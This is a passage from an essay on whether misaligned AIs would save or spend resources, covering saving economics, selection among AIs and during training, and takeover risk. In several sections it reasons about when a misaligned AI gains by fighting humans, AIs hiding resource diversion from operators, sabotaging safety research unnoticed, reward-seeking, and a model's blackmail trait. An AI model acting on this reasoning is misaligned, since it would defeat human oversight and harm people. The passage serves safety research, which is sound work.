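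The larger problem is that people want more as they get richer. According to the IMF, the world saved an average of 25.7% of its output from 2008 to 2017 and almost the same share in 2025, although output was growing by about 3% a year. People consumed more in proportion as they became richer. If they continue to do so, human consumption will never become a trivial share of output.

Some luxuries use up fewer resources than their price suggests. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) imagine quadrillionaires bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. The seller can invest the money, so the aligned side as a whole has lost nothing. Building a private moon, by contrast, would use up resources.

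### Saving when AI does most of the work

Today's saving rates are a weak guide to an economy run by AI, partly because most income now comes from work. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models an economy with three groups: workers, owners of ordinary capital and owners of artificial labour. Artificial labour does people's work, but its owners can expand it by investing, as they can with machinery. Each group saves a fixed share of its income, so total saving can change as automation moves income from workers to owners, even if nobody becomes more patient.

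Suppose workers save 10% of their wages and owners save 50% of their profits. If wages make up 60% of income, the economy saves 26% of its income. If automation cuts wages to 5% of income, the economy saves 48%. Edhan and Hellman use "breakaway" for the point at which owners' saving alone can pay for further automation. The shift in income towards owners can bring an economy closer to breakaway even when the latest step of automation slightly reduces output. After breakaway, workers' saving can still add to investment, but continued automation no longer depends on it.

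Saving could also fall. Trammell and Patel note that wealth now passes between generations mainly because young people save part of their wages for retirement and later spend it. If wages become negligible, so does this kind of saving. Saving would then depend on what the owners of capital want to do with their money.

Full automation would also change the reward for saving. At present, each extra machine is worth less when there aren't enough workers to use it, so saving more lowers returns. Once machines can do all the work, Trammell and Patel expect returns not to fall as capital accumulates. A country that saved more would then grow faster for as long as it kept doing so, which is not true of economies that depend on new labour-saving technology for growth.

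Economists' estimates of human preferences give a rough idea of how much people would save. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses a discount rate of 5% a year, within a range of 3% to 7%, and sets h in the Ramsey rule, the rate at which extra consumption loses value, to about 1.5. People with these preferences save a third of their income at a return of 10% and 56% at a return of 30%.

That is about double the present rate, but a misaligned AI with the same discount rate and an h of 1 would save 83%. The discount rates that *GATE* draws on usually include an allowance for people being richer later, so they probably overstate impatience. Correcting for this wouldn't close the gap, because with an h of 1.5 even perfectly patient people save at most two thirds of their income.

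People's h might fall as they get richer. *GATE* cites a review of 2,735 estimates, which found that people in richer countries are more willing to postpone consumption. The review's average for the United States corresponds to an h of about 1.7. If the same pattern held as incomes grew over time, three doublings of income would bring h close to 1. But this is a large extrapolation from a difference between countries, and the IMF's figures show advanced economies saving less than poorer ones.

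### The savers inherit

The aligned side's saving rate would also rise as its savers came to own more of its property, just as one patient goal can come to dominate an AI with many goals. In a December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel observe that the rich save more than the poor, all the way up the income distribution, and that big fortunes have often ended because somebody overspent. With full automation, a family that overspent could never earn its fortune back. They expect nearly everything to end up with those who start rich, save the most, invest for long-run growth and find ways to bind their heirs. Patel wrote in his summary of the essay that the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors would control all the galaxies.

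Suppose a tenth of human property belongs to people who save 90% of their income, and the rest to people who save 25%. At first, they save about 32% of their combined income. By the time an owner that reinvests everything would have doubled its property ten times, the first group owns 91% of human property and the average saving rate has risen to 84%. Humanity then has about six times as much property as it would have had at a constant 32% saving rate.

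This process could make people strong competitors without anyone planning it, but most people would own a tiny share of the result. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, wealth in the United States already scores 0.75, compared with 0.42 for income. Trammell and Patel put the figure for ownership of public shares above 0.9. They want heavy, progressive taxes on capital to prevent extreme inequality, and accept that these would slow growth by discouraging saving.

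A commenter on the essay thinks people may not own the capital at all, because rapid change creates new forms of capital that AIs will understand better than human investors do. The human share could then fall to roughly zero. This argument would apply fully to people who let a misaligned AI manage their money, but less to people with aligned AIs, whose advice should be about as good as a rival's.

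### Wei Dai and Christiano on short-term wishes

Christiano called the AI's greater concern for the long run a one-time advantage, which a majority might recover by taxing savers. He was considering only people's preferences about the long run. People who care less about the long run have less weight in that mix of preferences, and afterwards strategy-stealing works as before.

Wei Dai called this "too glib". If people thought carefully, they might wish they had put far more weight on the long run from the beginning. Even a one-time loss would then be serious by their own standards.

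The size of the loss depends on how much people invest. In Christiano's one-tenth example, the AI ends up with about a tenth of the influence. If people invested only a hundredth of their resources, an AI that started with 1% would end up with half. Another comment under the post questions whether the advantage happens only once, since people's preferences can be inconsistent over time. For example, people who plan every year to start saving the next year lose influence every year.

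Christiano replied that he was also worried about people who don't understand or care about the long run, especially that some would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. This is worse than failing to save, because the unaligned AI gains those resources.

Christiano wanted AIs to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them and stay in control, and he described such AIs as serving their users' short-term preferences. Dai's second objection was that these AIs would copy their users' mistakes. Dai argued that an AI that understood its users' real goals and planned for the long run would do much better, and so would a misaligned AI that exploited those mistakes.

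Christiano answered that by a short-term preference he meant something more like a wish to gain flexible influence and stay in control of it than an instruction to start a car company because cars are profitable. Dai thought this differed from the idea in Christiano's earlier writing, where an AI might learn only that its user wanted an appointment on Tuesday. He suspected that Christiano was switching between narrow wishes, which make an AI look safe, and broad ones, which make it look competitive.

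Christiano says that the narrow examples described steps in training, and that the finished AI would serve the user's preferences on reflection, roughly what the user would want after thinking it through under good conditions. A user may not know which resources will be useful in a century, but would still want the AI to collect them. If both the user and the AI understand that rivals are gathering something valuable, the AI should gather it too.

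Dai wasn't satisfied, and gave the example of a chess game against a superhuman AI. A player can see that the opponent is getting better positions, but can respond only by handing every move to another AI that plays to win. That gives up the control that corrigibility was supposed to protect.

Christiano's reply works better for mistakes about how to reach a goal than for decisions to spend. Somebody who buys the wrong computer chips would, on reflection, want the AI to have bought better ones, but a person can buy a house by the sea knowing what the money could have earned and still want the house. Abram Demski, another commenter, asked whether an AI that served short-term preferences would conclude that people wanted sweets and junk food. An AI that serves what people would want on reflection might refuse them the sweets, and a commenter called riceissa pointed out that people who disagree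 with their reflective selves are likely to be unhappy with it. Christiano expected such conflicts to be rare if the AI understood people well enough.

An AI aligned with what people would want on reflection would be patient only if reflection makes people patient. It might, since many people regret saving too little. But if someone would still choose to spend after long thought, that choice isn't a mistake for the AI to correct.

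### Taxing savers

Christiano's suggested remedy also has problems. Suppose people own 99% of resources and save a quarter of their income, while a misaligned AI owns 1% and saves all of its income. To stop the AI's share from growing, a government would have to take about 75% of its income. This would work if officials could tell which owner was the misaligned AI, but they might then prefer to shut it down. Christiano noted that a majority can often simply stop a minority from doing harm.

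If officials can't identify the AI, they have to tax everyone's capital alike. A 75% tax on returns would cut a 30% return to 7.5%. If the government handed out the revenue in equal payments, people with *GATE*'s preferences would cut their saving from 56% of income to about 6%, because the lower return would barely compensate them for waiting. A pure accumulator would still save everything it had left after tax. The tax would slow the AI's growth to 7.5% a year, but people's resources would grow at less than 2%. To avoid this, the government would have to invest the revenue instead of handing it out.

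Capital can also move to avoid a tax. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new investment in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the capital as the first after about a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return. Robot factories don't need a local workforce, so they could go almost anywhere, including international waters and space. A misaligned AI would have good reason to move its factories to wherever the tax was lowest.

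Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare many such policies in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They conclude that once AI can do all essential work, the scarce resource will be physical capital such as computers and robots, so only policies that spread its ownership or income will reduce inequality for long. In their model, profits that go to an autonomous AI have the same effect on a country's people as profits that go to foreign owners.

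Another option is to require savers to spend. Foundations in the United States generally have to spend 5% of their assets each year, and Trammell and Patel suggest that a similar minimum for individuals would stop the biggest savers from outgrowing everyone else. A high enough minimum would force a misaligned AI to behave like a spender. But Trammell and Patel note that owners might meet the requirement by "spending" on things closer to investment, such as research. The rule would also limit the patient humans whose saving keeps the aligned side competitive.

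### Trusts and limits on spending

People could instead raise their own saving by putting part of their property into a trust that reinvests all its income until growth slows. Nobody could spend the money before then, but people wouldn't have to decide in advance what it was for.

The table shows the effect of a trust over ten doublings. People again start with 99% of resources and save a quarter of the income from whatever they keep outside the trust. The misaligned AI starts with 1% and reinvests everything, and there is no alignment tax.

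| Share of human property in trust | Immediate cut in consumption | Human share after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 35% |
| 1% | 1% | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 98% |

With just a tenth of human property in trust, people keep 91% of resources, or 84% if the trust is subject to a 10% alignment tax. At a return of 30%, the property outside the trust grows by 7.5% a year, so people would return to their old level of consumption in about a year and a half. With half their property in trust, recovery would take about ten years.

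The trust mainly burdens the people alive when it begins. Someone who is 85 gives up a tenth of their consumption and may never benefit. Inheritance taxes would be a gentler way to fund the trust. Trammell and Patel argue that these taxes discourage saving less than other taxes on capital do, because people care less about what they leave to their heirs than about their own future spending, and about half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer.

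A limit on spending would spread the burden differently. At a return of 30%, a rule that let owners spend no more than 6% of their wealth each year would make them save at least 80% of their income. Someone with $100 million could still spend $6 million in the first year, but someone with $100,000 and no wage would have to live on $6,000. The allowance would double about every three years, but that wouldn't help them pay this year's rent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, so the limit would need to come with a minimum income.

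Growiec and colleagues discuss universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in the machines, as an alternative to a universal basic income paid in cash. People can spend cash straight away, but they can also sell a stake and spend the proceeds unless the law forbids it. Trammell and Patel therefore think a maximum spending rate might be necessary to stop people from running down assets that they and their descendants will have to live on forever. If nobody can sell their stake, universal basic capital works much like a trust divided into equal parts, but people can't use their own property in an emergency.

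These arrangements last only as long as people keep to them. Landowners once used the fee tail to stop their heirs from selling family land, but most Western countries abolished it one to two centuries ago. A large fund that voters can open will tempt every government that needs money. Trammell and Patel expect AIs to be better than people at committing to a policy, so an AI trustee might keep the fund closed when a human trustee would open it. But it would have to refuse the people it works for access to their own money, and if they had set the terms badly, they might have no way to change them.

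## Would competition remove the AIs that spend?

Suppose 100 misaligned AIs each own one unit of resources and earn the same return. Ninety-nine of them reinvest half their income and spend the rest, while one reinvests all of its income. That one starts with 1% of the total. After its resources have doubled ten times, it owns 24%. After about 13 doublings it owns as much as the other 99 together, and after 20 it owns 91%.

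If many misaligned AIs with different values grow side by side, the highest saving rate among them may matter more than the typical one.

Making savers rarer only delays this. If a million AIs start at equal size and only one saves everything, that one has as much as all the others combined after doubling 40 times. It has then grown about a trillionfold, but the total resources of all the AIs have grown only about two-million-fold, or 21 doublings. That is about half the 44 doublings it would take for human energy use to match the Sun's whole output.

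### Ramsey's two classes

Frank Ramsey ended his 1928 paper on saving with the conjecture that a society whose members differ in patience would settle into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, point out that his argument covers only an economy where nobody's wealth or consumption changes any more.

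*On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) proved the conjecture for such an economy when households can't borrow. In the only settled state, the most patient household owns all the capital, and every other household owns none and spends exactly its wages.

The result comes from falling returns. Suppose one AI discounts the future at 3% a year and the rest at 5%. While machines are scarce and return 10%, all the AIs have a reason to accumulate them. As machines accumulate, the return falls. Below 5%, the less patient AIs would rather spend their capital than keep it, while the patient one keeps saving. The return settles at 3%, when the patient AI owns everything and no longer wants to grow.

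The impatient households in Becker's model still earn wages, because nobody can take away their ability to work. An AI needs computers to work, so one that has sold its computers earns no wages. Its position is closer to that of the impatient households in Truman Bewley's 1982 model, who can borrow against future income. Bewley proved that after some time all but the most patient households consume nothing.

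Becker showed that the settled state exists but did not show that an economy will reach it. Mitra and Sorger proved that an economy always reaches it if households adjust their spending continuously. After some finite time, the most patient household owns all the capital, and wages and returns approach their final values. The proof assumes that households live forever and foresee all future prices, that one household is more patient than all the others, and that returns to capital fall towards zero as capital accumulates.

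If households decide only once per period, the result can fail. Economists have constructed examples in which capital fluctuates in cycles or chaotically, one in which an impatient household's capital never dies away, and one in which even the most patient household's capital repeatedly falls to zero.

Less patient agents can also keep some capital if new agents keep arriving. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin model an economy whose newcomers start with nothing. In the long run, the most patient agents may own all the capital, as Ramsey predicted, but less patient agents may also hold some. If developers keep launching new AIs with varied values, there may always be some that spend, though each new one would start with few resources.

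### Losing share without losing wealth

Returns might not fall if machines can do all the work, as Trammell and Patel expect. The economist Hayashi notes that with a constant interest rate, households still divide into two classes, but their class depends on how patient they are relative to the interest rate. The more patient class's wealth grows without limit, and the other's shrinks towards zero or subsistence.

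Suppose the return stays at 10% and three AIs have logarithmic values, with discount rates of 3%, 5% and 12%. Their resources grow by 7%, grow by 5% and shrink by 2% a year respectively. Competition takes away the influence of the AI with the 5% discount rate, as its share of all resources falls towards zero. But that AI may have little reason to mind, because it makes more paperclips every year for as long as growth lasts.

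Growth also means that the most patient AI doesn't always save the most. By the Ramsey rule, an AI's growth rate depends not only on its patience but also on h, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. At a return of 10%, a perfectly patient AI with an h of 2 grows at 5% a year, while an AI with a discount rate of 3% and an h of 1 grows at 7%. Competition favours the less patient AI when the return is above 6%. Below 6%, the perfectly patient AI grows faster, so a long boom and the slower period after it could select for different values.

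### Markets that select for accurate beliefs

Saving everything doesn't help an AI that invests badly. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied markets in which traders differ in their beliefs as well as their patience. They looked at Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Discount factors and beliefs alone then determine which traders survive and which lose everything in the long run. (How fast extra consumption loses value drops out because their economy stays within fixed bounds.)

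A trader with wrong beliefs loses its wealth through bets. Suppose an AI thinks a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time, and at even odds it always puts 60% of its wealth on heads and 40% on tails. Heads multiplies its wealth by 1.2 and tails by 0.8, so one of each leaves it with 96% of what it had. Over many tosses, its wealth shrinks by about 2% per toss. If it makes one such bet a year, the mistake slows its growth as much as adding two percentage points to its discount rate would.

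According to Blume and Easley, markets favour traders who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and whose starting beliefs don't rule out the truth. Among these traders, markets favour those with fewer unknown quantities to learn, because traders who are still learning lose money to those who already bet correctly. A misaligned AI that spends a little but forecasts well could therefore outlast one that reinvests everything but keeps making forecasting errors.

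All this requires complete markets, in which traders can bet on or insure against every possible event. Blume and Easley found that without complete markets, the result can fail and what traders want can affect who survives. Even impatient traders with false beliefs may then keep some wealth. In later work on asset prices, Blume and Easley showed that the earlier conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient.

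Real markets are far from complete. For example, an AI can't buy insurance against a government discovering and deleting it. So the economics gives a good reason to expect thrifty AIs to grow richer relative to spenders in similar positions, but it doesn't show that one AI will end up owning everything.

### Costly tastes and selfish AIs

Bostrom raised a similar worry in a 2004 paper on the future of human evolution. He considered a population in which some agents have tastes that use up resources, such as humour, art and friendship, while others only maximise their own reproduction. If those tastes don't bring in as many resources as they use, the agents that have them gradually disappear. Bostrom was worried about human values, but the argument applies equally to an AI that spends resources on paperclips.

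The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will favour selfish AIs. Selection can act on any competing systems that vary and pass on their traits, even without DNA. Companies create these conditions when they copy the AIs that perform well and drop the rest. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to earn more and other companies will tend to copy it. Digital generations can be minutes long, so this could happen quickly.

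Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. Making paperclips isn't selfish in this sense, because paperclips don't help spread the AI that made them. If Hendrycks is right, selection works against spending as well as kindness. This would happen even while humans choose which AIs to use, because a company that notices its AI diverting computing power to the AI's own ends will probably switch to a competitor's. But selection would also favour AIs that hide their spending well, and those might go on spending for a long time.

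The strategy that selection favours depends on the environment and isn't always the one with the best average result. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models copies of an agent that choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. Within a generation, the same choice is rewarded for every copy, and copies that choose wrongly leave no successors.

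An individual copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80% of the time. But if every copy does this, the whole line dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The line grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct, even though the average copy then succeeds only 68% of the time.

By the same reasoning, some spenders could survive competition. If humans occasionally shut down every AI that hoards resources, a line of copies would survive the first crackdown only if some of them were spenders. This works only if the danger hits all hoarders at once. If humans instead caught a few at random each year, hoarders could still outcompete spenders as long as they grew fast enough to make up for the losses.

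### The pull towards locusts

In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith asked how good values would fare in the long run against values better suited to competition. He worried most about "locust-like" value systems, whose holders, much like Shulman's Locusts, want only to grow and use up resources. He thinks selection steadily pushes values in this direction, because an agent that comes to value power or growth for its own sake may compete better.

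Carlsmith separates this problem from ordinary wasteful competition. Two paperclip AIs racing to settle space might each burn whole galaxies for a little extra speed. Both would prefer to slow down and keep the matter for paperclips, so they have a reason to make a deal. Locusts lack that reason because they want to burn the galaxies. If they also like building weapons, they lack the same reason to limit an arms race.

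Competition selects strongly against AIs that spend early but only weakly against those that plan to spend later, such as Shulman's Eudaimonians. So it could eliminate early spending and still leave AIs with a great variety of final goals.

Carlsmith concedes that his argument is "a little cheat-sy", because he gets to pick the competitor. For almost any set of values, one can imagine another that would beat it, but a real contest includes only the values that training or evolution happens to produce, and locusts may never be among them. He also doubts that competitiveness is a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land, and an AI that grows fastest in a peaceful market could be poor at defending itself.

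In a comment on the talk, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disputed how much locusts would destroy. He put the chance that defence beats attack in space at perhaps 80%. Objects in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach quickly, so whoever gets to a place first can hold it by using a small fraction of its resources for defence. On that view, ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. Greenblatt mentioned a major counterargument, that the most efficient large structures may be easy targets because they can't dodge.

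If Greenblatt is right, a spender keeps whatever it has already settled, though it ends up with less than a locust because it claimed less while there was still unclaimed territory. But if attacking takes fewer resources than defending, a spender could lose everything to a rival that had put its income into weapons.

### Selection during training

Selection also acts on an AI before it owns anything. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and other traits of those outputs spread along with them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average level of a trait changes between generations:

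change in trait = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω × Δs)

Here s measures how strongly an output shows the trait, and a training step multiplies that output's probability by ω. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if outputs that show the trait tend to become more likely. E is an average over the model's outputs before the step. Δs is the change in how strongly the same output shows the trait, which is zero for traits that an observer can read off the output itself.

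Suppose 20% of an agent's plans involve stockpiling computing power. If a training step makes those plans 1.5 times as likely because they often succeed, their share rises to 30%, even if the grader never checks for stockpiling. If training consists of short tasks in which stockpiling wastes time, those plans succeed less often than others and the habit fades.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic problems, each with a user's suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. The equation closely tracked this change. In a simpler simulation, traits became more common if they appeared with good answers and less common if they appeared with bad ones, but a trait absent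 from all outputs at the start could not spread.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They aim to find and change the pressures that produce misaligned traits, instead of correcting the traits afterwards. A developer could in principle use such measurements to see whether training on long business simulations was making models more likely to save their resources than spend them.

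The diversity of training may also matter. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and with enough diversity it can dominate even if it starts out rarer. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency takes roughly the same multiple of diversity to offset. A drive to acquire resources may have a similar advantage over a taste for one kind of program or object, because resources are useful in many more tasks.

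However, selection in training doesn't always produce the trait that theory predicts. In the LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated Højmark and colleagues' reward-seeking experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Vigji did not find the increase in reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues had found in o3.

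How an AI behaves at the start of training could explain some of these differences. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which an early lead tends to grow. If an agent tries one habit more often than another, training has more chances to reinforce it, so a common habit can crowd out a better one. An AI that starts out spending freely might keep doing so even though saving would have scored higher.

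Models can also inherit traits from one another. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini trained only on example responses. Two of the traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, came largely from the teacher model that wrote the examples. Having a different teacher write the responses to some small sets of prompts removed these traits, but leaving out those prompts did not. A model might pass a habit of saving to its successors in the same way, but none of these experiments measured saving.

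### What could stop selection

If a single AI takes control early, nothing selects against its spending. Bostrom's remedy in 2004 was a singleton, a decision-maker at the highest level with no rivals, such as a world government or a superintelligence. A misaligned singleton that spent a fifth of its income on paperclips would grow more slowly than it could, but no rival could overtake it. Selection might continue inside it, though. Carlsmith notes that selection can work at many levels at once, so subsystems that were good at gaining computing power could gradually displace the ones that made paperclips.

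Accurate copying, which Shulman also counted on, would also help spenders survive, because their descendants need not be savers. Selection also has no effect if the AIs are identical. If all 100 AIs in the opening example saved half their income and copied themselves perfectly, their shares would never change. But perfect copying doesn't protect spenders from a saver that exists from the start, as in the original example, which involves no mutation. Different companies will probably train AIs with different values, so the AIs are unlikely to start out identical.

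The spenders could also agree to limit growth. The 99 spenders own 99% of resources at first and could easily enforce a rule that everyone spends at least half of their income. They would have to act soon, because the saver owns almost a quarter of everything after ten doublings. But they may be too impatient to bother. If resources double every year and an AI discounts the future at 50% a year, a loss 13 years away matters about 0.5% as much to it as the same loss today. Impatient AIs would probably put too little into enforcement, and the saver could offer them paperclips now in return for leaving it alone.

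Humans could impose similar limits, for example by banning AIs with locust-like values or restricting the settlement of space. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require some restrictions like these, but the amount of control they involve frightens him. Authorities that can stop any dangerous competitor from growing can also stop harmless ones, and might lock in stagnation or tyranny.

Growth may also end before selection finishes. The table again starts with 100 equal AIs, one of which saves everything, and varies how much the other 99 save. Growth stops once total resources have doubled 44 times.

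| Saving rate of the other 99 | Doublings until the full saver would own half | Its share when growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 33 | 92% |
| 90% | 66 | 23% |
| 98% | 331 | 2% |

Competition removes heavy spenders long before growth ends, but most of the total still goes to AIs that spend a tenth of their income. Heavy spenders would also survive if growth ended earlier. If the AIs permanently divided up space when total resources had grown 32-fold, the AI that saved all its income would get only 21%, even against AIs that spent half of theirs.

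### Savers on the aligned side

Selection also operates on the aligned side, where the owners who save the most come to hold most of the property. Suppose the two sides start with equal resources, and on each side 99% of the property belongs to owners who save half their income and 1% to owners who save everything. The aligned side pays a 10% alignment tax. By the time misaligned owners who save everything have doubled their property 20 times, the aligned side owns 21% of the total. It would own 33% if everyone on both sides had saved half, and 20% if everyone had saved everything. So selection brings the outcome close to the one where everyone saves everything and the alignment tax has its full effect.

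The aligned side does much worse without full savers. Its share falls to about 4% if all its owners save half their income while the misaligned side keeps its thrifty 1%. Selection might also change what the aligned side wants, because the people who came to own most of its property would be those who cared least about spending it. An AI that served them faithfully might look more and more like Carlsmith's locusts.

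## Are impatient or easily satisfied AIs less dangerous?

Saving rates determine how resources are eventually divided only if neither side first takes the other's by force. The values that make an AI spend also affect whether it would try to seize resources. An easily satisfied AI has little to gain from winning everything. An impatient AI may not care about a victory that is years away, but it may not care about a distant payment or punishment either.

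### When fighting is worth the risk

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI that might defeat humanity, but can't be confident of it, is less threatening than the usual argument about resource drives suggests. It is less likely to win, so it has less reason to attack. Whether it attacks depends on how much it expects to get by cooperating, compared with what it would get from a successful attack and from a failed one.

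Let winning everything be worth 1 to the AI, and let a failed attack or a broken promise be worth 0. Humans offer a deal worth u, and the AI thinks they will keep it with probability q. It then gains by fighting if its chance of winning, p, satisfies

p > q × u

Suppose humans offer an AI 1% of all resources not to fight. If the AI has linear values, it gains by fighting whenever its chance of success is above 1%, even if it fully trusts the offer. Another AI might be 99% satisfied by the same offer. If it is 90% confident that humans will honor the offer, it gains by fighting only if its chance of success is above about 89% (0.9 × 0.99). An AI that wants more resources only to protect its paperclips is in a similar position to the second AI.

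In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon considers AIs that want copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe has room for that many copies, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of getting the whole universe. If that many copies would fill the universe, it prefers the 10% chance.

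If the maximum is far larger still, the AI's best hope may be that unknown physics gives access to vastly more resources. A small part of the universe might be almost as useful for physics experiments as the whole, so this AI too might accept a modest share. But the argument only works if the AI takes odds like one in 10^20 seriously, so it seems a weak basis for expecting peace.

Deals between humans and an AI are useful only within a certain range of relative power. If humans are much stronger, they don't need a deal, and if the AI is more confident of winning than of receiving what it was promised, even an offer that would fully satisfy it won't stop it. For cases between these extremes, Shulman suggested building AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it gets by winning.

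### Finding out what an AI wants

In 2026 Redwood Research published Alex Mallen's practical proposal along these lines. Developers would give an AI almost anything it wanted that was cheap to provide, as long as they didn't catch it undermining their control. Mallen compares such wants to hunger, which good people feel too, but which can drive people to steal if they have no honest way to get food.

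The main candidate for an easily satisfied desire is the desire for a high score, and current models show some signs of it. Developers could satisfy it by giving the AI a perfect score after each task. If the AI also wanted training to reinforce its behaviour, developers could compute the update from that score without applying it to the model they deploy.

To find the right payment, developers would start with a typical task and choose a neutral outcome, such as no payment, for an AI that they catch misbehaving. They would then offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a bonus for good work, and a gamble with a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wants most and a 1% chance of the neutral outcome. They would adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI is roughly indifferent, which means the payment is worth about 99% as much to it as the best cheap outcome. They would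 repeat this on other tasks and always pay what they promised.

This doesn't work for every easily satisfied preference. An AI might want developers to store its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) permanently. Developers will either store them or not, so they can't honestly offer a different outcome in each experiment. They would have to rely on hypothetical questions or on what the AI says it wants.

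According to Mallen, satisfied AIs would have less reason to take over or to help a developer's enemies, and more reason to admit to unintended preferences. They might also do better on work that humans can't easily check, because an AI that is sure of its score has no need to make bad safety research look good. But it might give up after its code fails a few tests. Mallen thinks a little training could fix this, though it might also make the AI less satisfied with small rewards.

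Mallen tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. The model received a draft of the proposal and a question about the history of the Stamp Act. It could choose either a $50 donation to charity, with another $5 if it answered well, or a 90% chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most. It generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two samples it reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it rejected both options. Mallen donated the $55.

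We can learn very little from the trial. As Mallen acknowledges, in one version of the question the donation was at least as good as the gamble. The model may also have thought developers would disapprove of the wrong answer, since a summary of its reasoning included "I'm not a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up".

### Where satisfying an AI fails

The procedure measures satisfaction against the best outcome developers can easily provide, so it can miss an ambitious goal that the AI hides. Mallen's example is an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once developers satisfy the 90%, the AI has only its ambitious motives left to pursue.

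Such an AI would still be cautious about open rebellion. If its easily satisfied wants are 99% met and it is 90% confident of receiving what it was promised, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.80, so it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 80%. But if it could sabotage safety research with no risk that humans would notice, it would lose nothing by doing so. Before developers met those wants, it might have spent that effort on its score.

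An AI that doubts humans will keep their side of a deal will fight at lower odds of success. Suppose a small amount of resources would fully satisfy an AI, but it thinks there is only a 50% chance that humans will hand them over. It then fights if its chance of success is above about 50%. The AI has some reason for doubt, since developers control most of what it sees and can even train false beliefs into it.

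The threshold also depends on the AI's estimate of its chances of winning. An overconfident AI might attack when it is likely to lose, and an AI far more powerful than humanity might be correctly confident that it would win. Mallen therefore doesn't expect the method to work indefinitely. The method may be most useful with AIs that can't yet take over but whose honest help with safety research would be valuable.

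### Training AIs to avoid gambles

Developers could also try to shape an AI's attitude to resources before they know what it wants them for. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AIs to prefer, for example, $40 for certain to a 50% chance of $100. The example value function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments. Value rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1. At $461, the AI already has 99% of the value it could get from owning the universe.

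Suppose this AI has a 50% chance of taking over and thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will pay what they promise. An offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. At 10% annual interest, that is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. An AI with linear values and the same beliefs would demand at least 98% of the universe.

The AI's level of risk aversion doesn't have to be exact. If the 0.01 in the formula were 10,000 times smaller, the AI would be almost risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000, but it would still cooperate for about $3.94 million. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because if the 0.01 were ten times larger, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than take a 51% chance of $394.

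Forethought expects this kind of risk aversion to also make AIs so reluctant to hold risky investments that they could hardly grow their wealth. A standard formula from finance supports the claim about reluctance. If shares return five percentage points more than a safe asset, with yearly swings of about 20 points, the example AI would hold only about $125 of shares, however rich it was.

A risk-averse AI could still put the rest of its money in safe assets and reinvest the interest. It would fall behind bolder investors, but risk aversion alone wouldn't make it spend.

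*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) tests whether developers can instil this attitude. The researchers wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to answer as if the description were always in the prompt. The training used open-ended situations and left out the multiple-choice gambles in the test.

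The two Gemma models ended up about as risk-averse as copies given the description in their prompts, while the two Qwen models improved much less. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. General knowledge scores barely changed. The largest consistent side effect was that all four models became more likely to prefer a reward soon over a larger one later. So training an AI to be cautious may also make it impatient.

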